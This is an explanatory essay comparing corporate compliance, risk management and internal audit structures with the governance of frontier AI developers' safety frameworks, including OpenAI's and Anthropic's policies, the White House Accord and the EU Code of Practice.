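# Independent compliance and audit functions in corporate governance as templates for AI developers

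## Why companies separate doing from checking, and how AI safety policies are made

Corporate governance is how a company's owners, directors and managers divide power over it. Banks and listed companies usually separate the people who take risks from the people who check them. Compliance officers check that staff follow the law and the company's policies. Chief risk officers measure risk across the company and monitor whether it stays within limits. Internal auditors test whether the company's controls work and report to the board of directors. Board committees made up of outside directors oversee the accounts, the auditors and sometimes the risks. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to build similar functions.

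A bank's compliance officer mostly checks conduct against rules that legislatures and supervisors wrote. Checkers at a frontier AI developer work largely from a safety framework, the company's own published policy on which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. The same few executives may write that policy, amend it, judge whether a new model falls under it and decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). OpenAI's executive leadership may also propose changes to the rules that govern the decision.

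### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, after METR, which evaluates AI models, introduced the idea earlier that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such frameworks by December 2025. In most of them, the company promises that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain protections in place before going further.

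OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly typical example. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two capability thresholds in each area, "High" and "Critical". For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to novices with only basic technical training in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI tests models against these thresholds during development and before release. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, and is supposed to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be good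 enough at that level.

Much depends on words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, describes the company's finding on a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Such a judgement can err on the side of caution, and OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. But the company is judging its own product under its own definition.

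Some companies also promise more than others in their frameworks. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had provisions for updating the policy. METR counted Anthropic's framework as having both kinds of halting condition, based on a version that the company replaced two months later.

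Companies have several reasons to make such promises. A threshold fixed in advance gives engineers time to build a safeguard before a model needs it. Companies also compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became interested in the practice after a few candidates gave them this reason. Governments pressed companies too, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks.

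California's SB 53 now applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each failure to comply with that framework (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The statute lists the topics the framework must cover but leaves the thresholds to the company. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has stricter requirements for method, since signatories must use measurable risk tiers and normally bring in outside evaluators, but they still define the tiers themselves.

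A company can put its most ambitious promises in a separate document from the one it writes to comply with the law. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European requirements, and uses its *Preparedness Framework* to set out its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document, and its main safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), opens with the description "our voluntary framework". California's fines may not apply to promises that appear only in the voluntary documents.

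### Five jobs, and who does them

Governing by rules requires five jobs: writing the rule, carrying it out, checking that it was followed, deciding what happens after a breach, and changing the rule. A small loan shows how a bank divides these jobs.

Suppose a US national bank has $100 million of capital, and a loan officer wants to lend $12 million to a builder. In most cases, federal law limits the bank's lending to any one borrower to 15% of its capital, which here is $15 million. The bank's board has set a stricter limit of $10 million. Congress and the board wrote these rules, and the loan officer's department has to follow them. Risk staff, who earn no commission on the loan, check the application before the bank lends any money. Internal auditors later review a sample of loan files and report to the board, and government examiners can read the same files.

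If the officer makes the $12 million loan anyway, management and the board decide what follows. She might lose her bonus, or the bank might sell part of the loan. If she had lent $16 million, the bank's supervisor could also issue orders and fines. The board can raise its own limit to $13 million at its next meeting, which would allow another $12 million loan, but it cannot change the $15 million limit.

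So banks also follow rules they wrote themselves and can loosen. The damage is limited because the loan officer does only one of the five jobs, and because the bank must also stay within a second limit that it did not write and cannot change.

OpenAI separates these jobs less, since one internal group helps write the rules, check safeguards and change the rules. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's internal safety leaders, approves the descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm, on which the thresholds are based. It also reviews whether safeguards are good enough. It may propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as may the chief compliance officer, the general counsel, the heads of several safety and security functions, and executive leadership. Leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendations. OpenAI's legal department runs the update process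 and presents material updates to a board committee "for oversight". That phrase does not clearly include a power to refuse an update, although the committee can separately require changes to safety procedures and halt a release.

In one episode, Anthropic did all five jobs itself. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under its own policy and listed its shortfalls in a log that is still online (Anthropic, 2026). The policy called for tests at least every three months, and one round had finished three days late. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk, explained that the extra days had produced better tests, and lengthened the interval to six months in the new version of the policy. The company had written the rule, missed it, found the breach, decided that little should follow and changed the rule. Three days is trivial, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the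 matter. But a more serious breach could have taken the same route, because the policy had no second limit behind it like the $15 million limit behind the bank's $10 million one.

The company has since added some outside checking. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's review for the research organisation GovAI, covers the February 2026 rewrite and notes that a third party now examines each year whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. The review still concludes that Anthropic "sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and decides what to redact".

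AI developers that write their own rules can become either less or more cautious. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one; it had earlier promised to release nothing above "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). When Anthropic rewrote its rules, it dropped language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risk acceptable. Yet in November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. A day earlier it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, and it based the later determination on what it expected from future models, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On 30 November its chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced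 models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

That pause came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It is evidence against the view that a company will always interpret its own rules in its own favour, but weaker evidence that the rules caused it. After the February rewrite, the policy stated only that Anthropic remained free to pause, so management chose to stop and can choose to start again. Anthropic had also redefined the threshold in February and clarified it in April, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a further update to the threshold since the previous report.

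There is a decent case for letting developers rewrite their rules this often. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and few legislatures could have kept up. Williams and Freund argue that frameworks must evolve with the models, and that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will follow. But Anthropic has acknowledged that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. A company that writes its own policy can respond to that pressure by interpreting the threshold in its own favor or by redrafting it.

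### Where the corporate designs came from

Companies have compliance officers largely because of prosecutors. In 1991 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges, offered lower fines to convicted companies that already had an effective programme for preventing and detecting crime, with senior staff in charge of it. From 1999 the Justice Department told prosecutors to weigh such programmes when deciding whether to charge a company. Settlements, particularly in health care, often required companies to appoint a compliance officer.

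The three lines model grew out of banking practice. The Institute of Internal Auditors codified it in 2013 as the "three lines of defense" and revised it in 2020 under its present name. The first line provides the company's products and manages their risks. The second supports and challenges the first. The third, internal audit, gives the board independent assurance, meaning an evidence-based conclusion from people who did not do the work. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, reports that most listed companies have adopted the model and that it is especially popular in finance, though it has critics.

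Independent audit committees in the United States took their present form after two frauds. Enron, an energy trader, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that its finance chief ran, which the company had waived its ethics code to allow. WorldCom, a telephone company, had booked billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments and filed for bankruptcy in July 2002. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that month. The Act requires a committee of independent directors at each listed company to hire, pay and oversee the outside auditor, and requires the chief executive and finance chief to personally certify the company's financial reports.

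Large banks had risk officers before the 2008 financial crisis, but later inquiries found that risk staff at several of them lacked the standing to restrain the businesses that went on to lose the most. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Rules that the Federal Reserve issued in 2014 to implement the act require the largest US banking groups to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

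AI developers are now borrowing from all of this. The most visible example is the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies signed in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Developers cannot so easily borrow the outside rules that came with the original compliance and audit functions. Compliance officers had the criminal law to work from, and audit committees had accounting standards that no single company controlled.

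### What "independent" means

People use the word for at least four different things, and an officer can easily have one without the others.

The most familiar kind of independence is based on position in the organisation. It depends on the reporting line, meaning who directs an officer's work and decides on their appointment, pay and dismissal. In Schuett's account, internal audit is separate from senior management and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks this kind of independence, whatever the quality of its advice, because it consists of company leaders and advises other company leaders.

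According to the website AI Productivity, Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. The officer oversees compliance with the company's safety framework. As a co-founder, Kaplan has the authority to make colleagues listen, but he also has a large financial interest in the company's success. Nothing suggests that this interest has led him to misjudge anything, but a bank would hesitate to give the equivalent post to someone with such a large stake in the business.

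Checkers also should not review their own work. Self-review can fail even when no money is at stake, because someone who designed a test is badly placed to notice what it misses. A chief science officer who also oversees compliance may have to assess research that he directs. The Safety Advisory Group approves a description of how a model might cause harm and later judges whether the safeguards address the harms it describes, so an error in the description can go unnoticed when the group reviews the safeguards.

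Independence also depends on who controls appointment, pay and dismissal. If an officer reports to the board but the chief executive can fire her, the formal line to the board may be worth little. Whole teams can be vulnerable too. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary. The team had no protection against this, though its duties may have survived intact. Kodama and Chen note, however, that signatories of the European code promise to keep risk staff independent and to give them incentives to estimate risk correctly.

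Outside reviewers are more independent of the company's management and less likely to be reviewing their own work, but the company usually chooses and pays them, and they know less about its models than its staff do. Anthropic has argued that broad external review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to carry it out. Williams and Freund reply that a developer could help create such organisations by committing in advance to be their customer.

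## Dividing the work among builders, overseers and auditors

Under the three lines model, whoever runs an activity is responsible for the risks it creates. A bank's lending department, which is part of the first line, earns the interest on a loan, so it also has to manage the risk that the borrower defaults. Risk managers and compliance staff make up the second line. They supply expertise that lenders lack, draft policies, track figures such as the number of incidents, and object when the lenders' controls are not working, but the lenders remain responsible for managing the risk. Second-line staff are still part of management and usually report up to the same chief executive as the lenders.

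Schuett (2022) writes in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that internal auditors, the third line, "supervise the supervisors, so to speak". They are outside management and assess both lenders and risk managers.

The board delegates authority to management and oversees internal audit. Management reports to the board on expected results, actual results and remaining risk, and the auditors report to the board separately. Auditors and managers have to coordinate, since an auditor who does not know that a department is replacing its software may spend a month testing the old version.

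The separate report matters because outside directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from its executives. Schuett argues that to oversee those executives, directors need an independent ally inside the company.

The Institute of Internal Auditors renamed and revised the model in 2020. The 2013 version treated the lines as successive barriers against loss and placed the board and senior management outside them, as the people the lines served. In the 2020 version, managing risk is also meant to help a company reach its goals. The board is now part of the model and has its own duties, including setting up an independent internal audit function. The lines are roles instead of departments, so one team may hold both first-line and second-line roles. Internal audit must still be independent of management. If the head of audit takes on some management work, someone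 else must provide assurance on that work.

### One finding, from the test to the board

Suppose a developer's policy has a threshold like OpenAI's "High" level for biology, which concerns help to novices. Testers recruit 60 people with no laboratory training and ask them to write a plan for a harmless stand-in task. Half use the new model, and half use only a search engine. The people with the model get 45% of the steps right, and the others get 20%.

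The model's research lead is responsible for this result. She records the risk and decides with her managers how to respond. Safeguards engineers build a filter that blocks 97 out of 100 dangerous requests in their own tests. The research lead tells the executives that the model has probably crossed the threshold and that the filter is good enough for release.

The risk team, which built neither the model nor the filter, asks whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's best performance and whether the engineers' 100 requests resemble what a determined attacker would write. The team translates the requests into other languages, and the filter stops only 80 of them. The team tells the research lead, and the chief risk officer tells the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The engineers improve the filter until it stops 95 of the translated requests, and the executives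 release the model.

Internal auditors have no vote on the release, because they would later have to audit their own decision. They might hire outsiders to attack the model and see whether other staff missed a risk, but mostly they check whether the process worked. They ask whether the test took place when the policy required it, whether the risk team saw every result or only the ones the research lead chose to send, and who closed the objection about other languages and on what evidence. In this case, the auditors discover that an engineer switched the filter off for one group of business customers after the release. They report this to the board's audit committee, along with management's deadline for fixing it, and later check that the fix is in place.

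So the executives tell the directors that the filter stops 95 of 100 dangerous requests, and the auditors tell them that for some customers it stops none. Without internal audit, the directors would hear only the executives' account, which the executives believed.

### Where safety teams fit

In December 2022, Schuett proposed how AI companies could fill these roles. The first line would begin with the senior researchers who lead individual projects at a research laboratory, or the managers of individual AI products at a large technology company. Responsibility would then rise to one executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. Schuett advised against splitting this responsibility among several executives because that can dilute it.

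He proposed risk managers and lawyers for the second line. Large technology companies already had risk teams, but these mostly dealt with dangers to the business, such as lawsuits and damage to its reputation. He preferred to widen their duties rather than create a separate AI risk team, which might leave staff unsure who was responsible. A chief risk officer would be accountable for the whole process. Smaller laboratories usually had no risk team and would have to create one or give the work to existing staff.

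The large companies had internal auditors, but they often neglected AI's risks to society and had to start covering them. The laboratories usually had no internal auditors and had to create the role, even if only one person filled it. An ethics board could also do some of this work if it was independent of management.

On balance, Schuett advised companies not to use technical safety teams as a second line, noting that these teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for managing risk. But he wrote this nine months before the first safety framework appeared. Frameworks have since made dangerous-capability tests and judgements about safeguards central to the decision to release a model, and the people who know how to do both mostly work in safety teams.

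His rule for lawyers helps to place these teams. Lawyers belong to the first line if they are responsible for making sure the company complies, and to the second if they only advise and have no power to decide. Applied to the teams at a frontier developer, the rule gives roughly this result:

| Team | Main work | Closest line | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trainers | Build the model | First | Little, since they create the risk |
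| Safeguards engineers | Build filters, monitoring and access limits | First | They often also judge whether a safeguard is good enough |
| Capability testers | Measure what dangerous things a model can do | Second | They move towards the first line if a research lead controls what they test |
| Alignment researchers | Try to make models behave as people intend | First, when their methods go into the model | They act as a second line when they look for flaws in colleagues' methods |
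| Internal safety advisory group | Reviews the evidence and advises leaders | Second | It joins the first line if it makes the release decision |

None of these teams is internal audit, because all of them take part in the process that an auditor would assess.

Safety teams are hard to classify as builders or overseers because testing a safeguard is part of building it. An engineer attacks a filter to see whether it works, then fixes the weaknesses she finds. After several rounds, the filter does well on her tests, partly because she designed it against them. If the company uses those results as evidence that the model is safe to release, she has reviewed her own work, though she has done nothing improper. It is difficult to give that judgement to someone else when only a few people understand how such filters fail, and each specialist who moves to a separate oversight department leaves fewer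 people to build safeguards.

A developer could have its specialists assess each other's work, so that the engineers who built the biology filter assess the cybersecurity filter and vice versa. This costs little and stops people from assessing their own work, although both groups may still share a manager, a bonus scheme and a release date.

The 2020 version of the model allows this kind of mixing between the first and second lines, which leaves internal audit as the only group inside the company that has to stay separate. A developer with mixed safety teams therefore depends more on its auditors than a bank does.

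Executives, too, can have roles in more than one line. Anthropic's chief science officer, who could head the first line in Schuett's scheme, also became its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024.

Also in 2024, an Anthropic researcher described the company's board as its third line, which drew objections. In the model, internal audit provides assurance to the board. The description has some merit, because the board is outside management, can replace the chief executive, and may be the only body in a small company that fits the role. But directors who meet a few times a year will not read test logs or find out that someone has switched off a filter. If a company counts them as its third line, it can appear to have all three lines while nobody does the auditors' work and the directors rely on the executives for their information.

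### The White House Accord

The two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 uses President Trump's preferred term for AI in its title. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that it is also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed it for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX.

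The accord has four layers, which Mascellino sets out:

1. Companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team should check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
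3. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board should oversee the teams that run the controls, receive reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems.

The controls in the first layer belong mostly to the model's first line. The external auditor in the third layer corresponds to what the Institute of Internal Auditors calls an external assurance provider, which works alongside the three lines but is not one of them. The committee in the fourth layer is part of the board.

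The internal team in the second layer is harder to place. It looks like internal audit, because the board committee is supposed to hear from "internal auditors" and the accord describes no other team that fits. In that case the accord has no separate second line, and nobody has the job of challenging the research lead before a release. If the team is instead a second line of risk staff, the accord has no internal audit. In either case, a company could fill the missing role voluntarily.

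The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Semafor reported the deadlines on 3 December and the White House published them that evening, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

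These dates make the internal team's role even less clear. A team that "monitors model safety" sounds like the people who run the controls in the first layer, whereas the accord calls for a team that checks whether those controls work. A company might meet the December deadline by renaming its existing safety team. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because each company has to choose its auditor a month before it has to settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. An auditor that starts early could help improve the standards, but it would then be auditing work it had helped shape. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

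The White House announced no way to enforce these voluntary promises, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text leaves open whether the measures could later become law. Duball quotes Zuckerberg calling the accord "a start". Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but argued that other questions about governing frontier AI remained open.

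### The European allocation

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to the three lines model. In its Commitment 8, signatories promise to define who is responsible for "systemic" risks, the Code's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Code names four responsibilities, which fit the model and the accord as follows:

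| Role in the three lines model | EU Code, Commitment 8 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Oversight | Independent board committee |
| First line | Ownership | Internal controls |
| Second line | Support and monitoring | No clear equivalent |
| Internal audit | Assurance | Internal team that checks the controls |
| External assurance | Assurance, where appropriate | External auditor or evaluator |

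The Code also suggests who should hold each responsibility, and a signatory that follows these suggestions can presume that it has met this part of the commitment. A board committee or another independent body would handle oversight. Executives who run research or product development would have ownership. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, would handle support and monitoring, and must not also run research or products. Someone like a head of internal audit would handle assurance and report on it to the board or another independent body.

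The rule about the executive in charge of support and monitoring solves part of the problem with safety teams. Engineers below this executive might still both build and judge a safeguard, but the executive who collects their judgements and reports them to the chief executive would not also be responsible for releasing the model. A chief science officer who directs research could not hold that post under the proposed arrangement.

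Commitment 8 requires external assurance only "as appropriate", whereas every company that signed the accord promised to hire an auditor. Other parts of the Code bring in outside evaluators, but they test models rather than check whether a company's staff did their jobs. Under Commitment 8, signatories also promise to give the responsible people enough staff, money and computing power, and to let employees raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The accord's four layers include nothing similar.

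### The criticisms from banking

Banks have used the three lines model for longer than anyone else, and some of the harshest criticism of it comes from banking. The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up in 2012 after the scandal over banks' rigging of the Libor interest rate, concluded in 2013 that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Regulators had encouraged banks to adopt the model, but the Commission said that it had blurred responsibility and that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in the money.

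Extra checkers can make each person less careful. Davies and Zhivitskaya, who studied how banks use the model, summed up this complaint in a line Schuett quotes: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". In the biology example, the research lead might send forward a filter she has doubts about because she assumes the risk team will object if the problem is serious. The risk team might let a weak test pass because auditors will look at it later.

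Defenders of the model answer that it makes only the first line the owner of the risk, so a bank where nobody feels responsible has applied it badly. Schuett adds that gaps also appear in companies that don't use the model, for example when two teams each assume the other is dealing with a danger. Both points are fair, but the first can excuse almost any failure. If many banks apply the model badly, a newcomer should expect to do the same unless it changes something. The Commission's remedies included making named senior bankers personally responsible for particular risks and protecting the heads of risk, compliance and audit from pressure.

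A 2015 paper by Arndorfer and Minto for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute was more specific about where the lines fail. Schuett summarises its four points. Risk-takers earn more from profit than from caution. Risk and compliance staff work too closely with the risk-takers and pick up their attitudes. Those staff often lack the skill to question what the risk-takers do. The quality of internal audit depends on the individual auditors.

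An AI developer probably has less trouble than a bank finding skilled people for its second line, at least if its safety researchers do the job, since they may understand the models as well as the people who train them. For the same reason, it has more trouble keeping the second line from getting too close to the people it oversees. Auditors are more likely to lack the necessary skills. In 2022, Schuett described AI-specific internal auditing as a profession "still in its infancy", and a developer that needs an auditor who can follow a dispute about a filter's test results may have to train one.

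Zhivitskaya's research also raises the problem that risk staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Capability testers may similarly depend on the training team for model access, computing power and news of new versions. A tester who is given a weaker version will honestly report that the model is below the threshold, even if the stronger version exceeds it.

Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line of external auditors and government bank supervisors, both working closely with internal audit. Supervisors could then learn from the internal auditors' reports, and the internal auditors could turn to someone besides their own board. Critics reply that more lines would further complicate the model, and that neither banks nor regulators wanted another reorganisation. If too many checkers already blur responsibility, adding two more could blur it further. Schuett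 also notes that companies may hesitate to show external auditors sensitive research, and that these auditors usually see the company only at a single point in time.

Supervisors examine banks whether or not anyone calls them a fourth line, so for a bank the argument is partly about labels. For an American AI developer, it is about whether such a supervisor should exist. The accord provides for external auditors but no supervisor, and Trump has argued that AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft did not sign the accord, but its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes further, proposing rigorous internal evaluation, assessment by qualified outsiders, and mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Arndorfer and Minto's supervisors would also examine whether the company's checkers are doing their work, whereas these government testers would examine only the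 model, so a developer could pass their test while ignoring its own risk team.

Supporters often point to how widely companies use the three lines model. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it, though this figure leaves out respondents who had not heard of it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%, and 96% at financial institutions. But companies may keep the model because regulators recommend it or because their competitors have it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. Such studies are difficult because researchers cannot easily run a randomised trial on how companies organise themselves, and two companies that claim to follow the model may have little in common. Schuett treats the model's popularity as weak evidence in its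 favour and its failure to prevent past scandals as weak evidence against it.

The evidence is somewhat better for internal audit on its own. Several studies found that it strengthens a company's controls and helps prevent and detect fraud. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample is small, and an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing the risk. Still, internal audit is the best-supported part of the model, and in 2022 AI laboratories usually lacked it.

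## Chief compliance officers: reporting lines and protection from dismissal

A chief compliance officer belongs to the second line, so she works for the management whose conduct she checks. Legislators, prosecutors and regulators have tried several ways to make her independent, and these differ mostly in what happens when she and the chief executive disagree.

Suppose the compliance officer at a frontier developer learns, three days before a launch, that testers skipped a biology test the company's safety framework requires. The chief executive thinks an earlier test was close enough and wants to go ahead. The officer's options depend on how the company has set up her job.

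### Access to the board

Even the weakest of these designs, set out in the US Sentencing Guidelines, lets the compliance officer bypass the chief executive. The Guidelines require that the person who runs a compliance programme day to day have adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or one of its committees. That person must report periodically to senior executives, but to the board only "as appropriate".

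In 2010 the Sentencing Commission gave companies a reason to give their compliance officers direct access to the board. A company usually loses credit for its compliance programme if senior managers took part in the crime. It can now keep the credit if, among other conditions, it found the crime before outsiders did, reported it promptly, and had given its compliance officer express authority to speak to the board in person. That authority must cover reporting any suspected crime promptly and reporting at least once a year on how the programme is working.

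The credit takes three points off the score that sets the fine. A company with 5,000 or more employees whose senior managers took part in the crime starts at ten points, which means a fine of two to four times a base amount. With the credit, it has seven points, and the range is 1.4 to 2.8 times the base. If the base is $10 million, the range falls from $20–40 million to $14–28 million.

Prosecutors use the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* when deciding whether to charge a company. They ask whether its compliance programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and power to work, and whether it works in practice. The department added the words about resources and power in 2020; before that, the second question was whether the company had implemented the programme effectively. To assess the compliance officer's independence, prosecutors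 consider her seniority, her staff and her autonomy from management, such as direct access to the board. They also ask how often she meets the directors and whether executives attend those meetings. The guidance neither recommends nor forbids any particular reporting line, as Michael Peregrine, a corporate lawyer, points out in *Revisiting Compliance Program Reporting Relationships* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

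The September 2024 version of the US Justice Department's "Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs" added a question about whether a company spends much more on technology for finding business than on technology for detecting risk. Prosecutors could compare how much computing power an AI developer gives its capability testers with how much it gives the people training its models.

In the case of the skipped test, access lets the officer call a director before the launch. Otherwise, the directors might never hear of the problem. But the chief executive may still set her bonus and may be able to dismiss her a month later, and she knows this when she decides whether to call.

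### Separation from the general counsel

The inspector general of the US health department wants more distance between the compliance officer and other executives. When a drug company or hospital chain settles allegations of defrauding public health programmes, it often signs a corporate integrity agreement with the inspector general, usually for five years. ACC Docket's *An Open Letter to the US Department of Justice Criminal Division* quotes the standard clause, which requires the compliance officer to be an employee and a member of senior management who reports directly to the chief executive. She must not be, or work under, the general counsel (the company's top lawyer) or the chief financial officer, and she must not act as a lawyer for the company or supervise its lawyers. She also chairs a committee of senior executives from departments such as sales, research and finance.

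The inspector general is less strict with companies that have not signed such an agreement. In a footnote to its 2003 guidance for drug manufacturers, the office called it "generally not advisable" to place compliance under the general counsel or finance chief. It has been firmer with hospitals and other health care providers, whose compliance officers it expects not to be subordinate to the legal department "in any manner". *The Role and Place of Compliance Within Life Sciences* (Boozang and Glynn, 2018) quotes both passages and describes the dispute behind them.

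People who favour separating the compliance officer from the general counsel argue that the two jobs conflict. A general counsel defends the company, while a compliance officer looks for wrongdoing inside it and sometimes has to report what she finds to the authorities. If she works for the general counsel, findings that could lose the company a lawsuit go first to the person responsible for defending it. Lawyers may also stretch attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice secret from courts and regulators, to cover findings that are not really legal advice. In 2003 Senator Charles Grassley complained of "the stench of conflict" at the hospital company Tenet, where one person held both posts.

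Their opponents reply that much of compliance consists of working out what the law requires, which is a lawyer's job. A general counsel usually has the chief executive's attention already, whereas a separate compliance officer may not. If the two work together, Boozang and Glynn write, they can also give the chief executive and board the same advice. An executive who hears two opinions may choose the one he prefers. Privilege also has a legitimate use, since employees may be franker with a lawyer. A small company may not be able to afford both posts.

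Each profession tends to prefer the arrangement that gives it more authority. Jim Nortz, a compliance consultant, wrote the letter in ACC Docket that asks the Justice Department to present the integrity-agreement clause as a model for all companies. Peregrine, who welcomed the department's refusal to encourage "compliance silos", is a partner at a law firm. Boozang and Glynn are law professors, and a forum of drug-industry compliance staff funded their project, though they say the forum had no control over the content.

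Companies also differ in how they structure the role. In a 2014 survey that Boozang and Glynn cite, 62% of respondents from the drug industry had a stand-alone compliance officer, and compliance reported directly to the chief executive in just over half of cases. Across all industries, stand-alone officers were still a minority in 2018, and reporting to the general counsel may have been the most common arrangement.

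As a compromise, some boards leave the compliance officer under the general counsel but give her direct access to the chief executive and regular meetings with the audit committee, which is responsible for monitoring her autonomy. Even specialists seem unsure how much the formal reporting line matters. The Volkov Law Group's *Unpacking the Justice Department’s Compliance Remediation Standards (Part I of II)* interprets the Justice Department's 2016 policy on foreign bribery and suggests that an officer under the general counsel is probably independent if she reports to the board every quarter, partly in private session, and sits on committees where she can see what other departments are doing. But the firm also finds it hard to imagine an independent officer without a direct line to the chief executive, except at smaller companies.

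Boozang and Glynn conclude that separation is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence but makes it more likely. They admit that it is easier to measure whether a structure satisfies regulators than whether it works. Their ten ingredients of independence include access to all the information the officer needs and to independent legal counsel, as well as the authority to approve how the company resolves a compliance problem. With that authority, the officer in the example could refuse to treat the skipped test as settled.

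A frontier developer has an extra reason to keep compliance separate from its legal department. California can fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework, so a careful lawyer has reason to prefer vague promises and to keep any discussion of a breach privileged. A drug company's general counsel may have the same incentives but cannot rewrite the law the company must follow, whereas OpenAI's legal department manages updates to the company's framework.

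The larger conflict at an AI developer is probably with whoever runs research or products, because that person wants the model finished and released. The integrity-agreement clause doesn't cover this conflict, so a developer that adopted the clause would have to add that the compliance officer must not be, or work for, the head of research or the head of products.

### Board control of pay and dismissal

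Neither design stops the chief executive from dismissing the officer. A rule for investment funds does. A mutual fund usually has no staff of its own, and an outside management company, called its adviser, chooses the investments and often employs the fund's compliance officer as well. In December 2003, three months after New York's attorney general exposed advisers who had let favoured clients trade at other investors' expense, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 38a-1. It has five main protections:

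- The fund's board, including a majority of its independent directors, must approve the officer's appointment and pay.
- Only the board can remove her, again with the approval of a majority of the independent directors.
- She must give the board a written report at least once a year, covering how the fund's policies have worked, any material changes to them and every material compliance problem since the last report.
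- She must meet the independent directors separately at least once a year.
- Nobody at the fund or its adviser may coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence her in her work.

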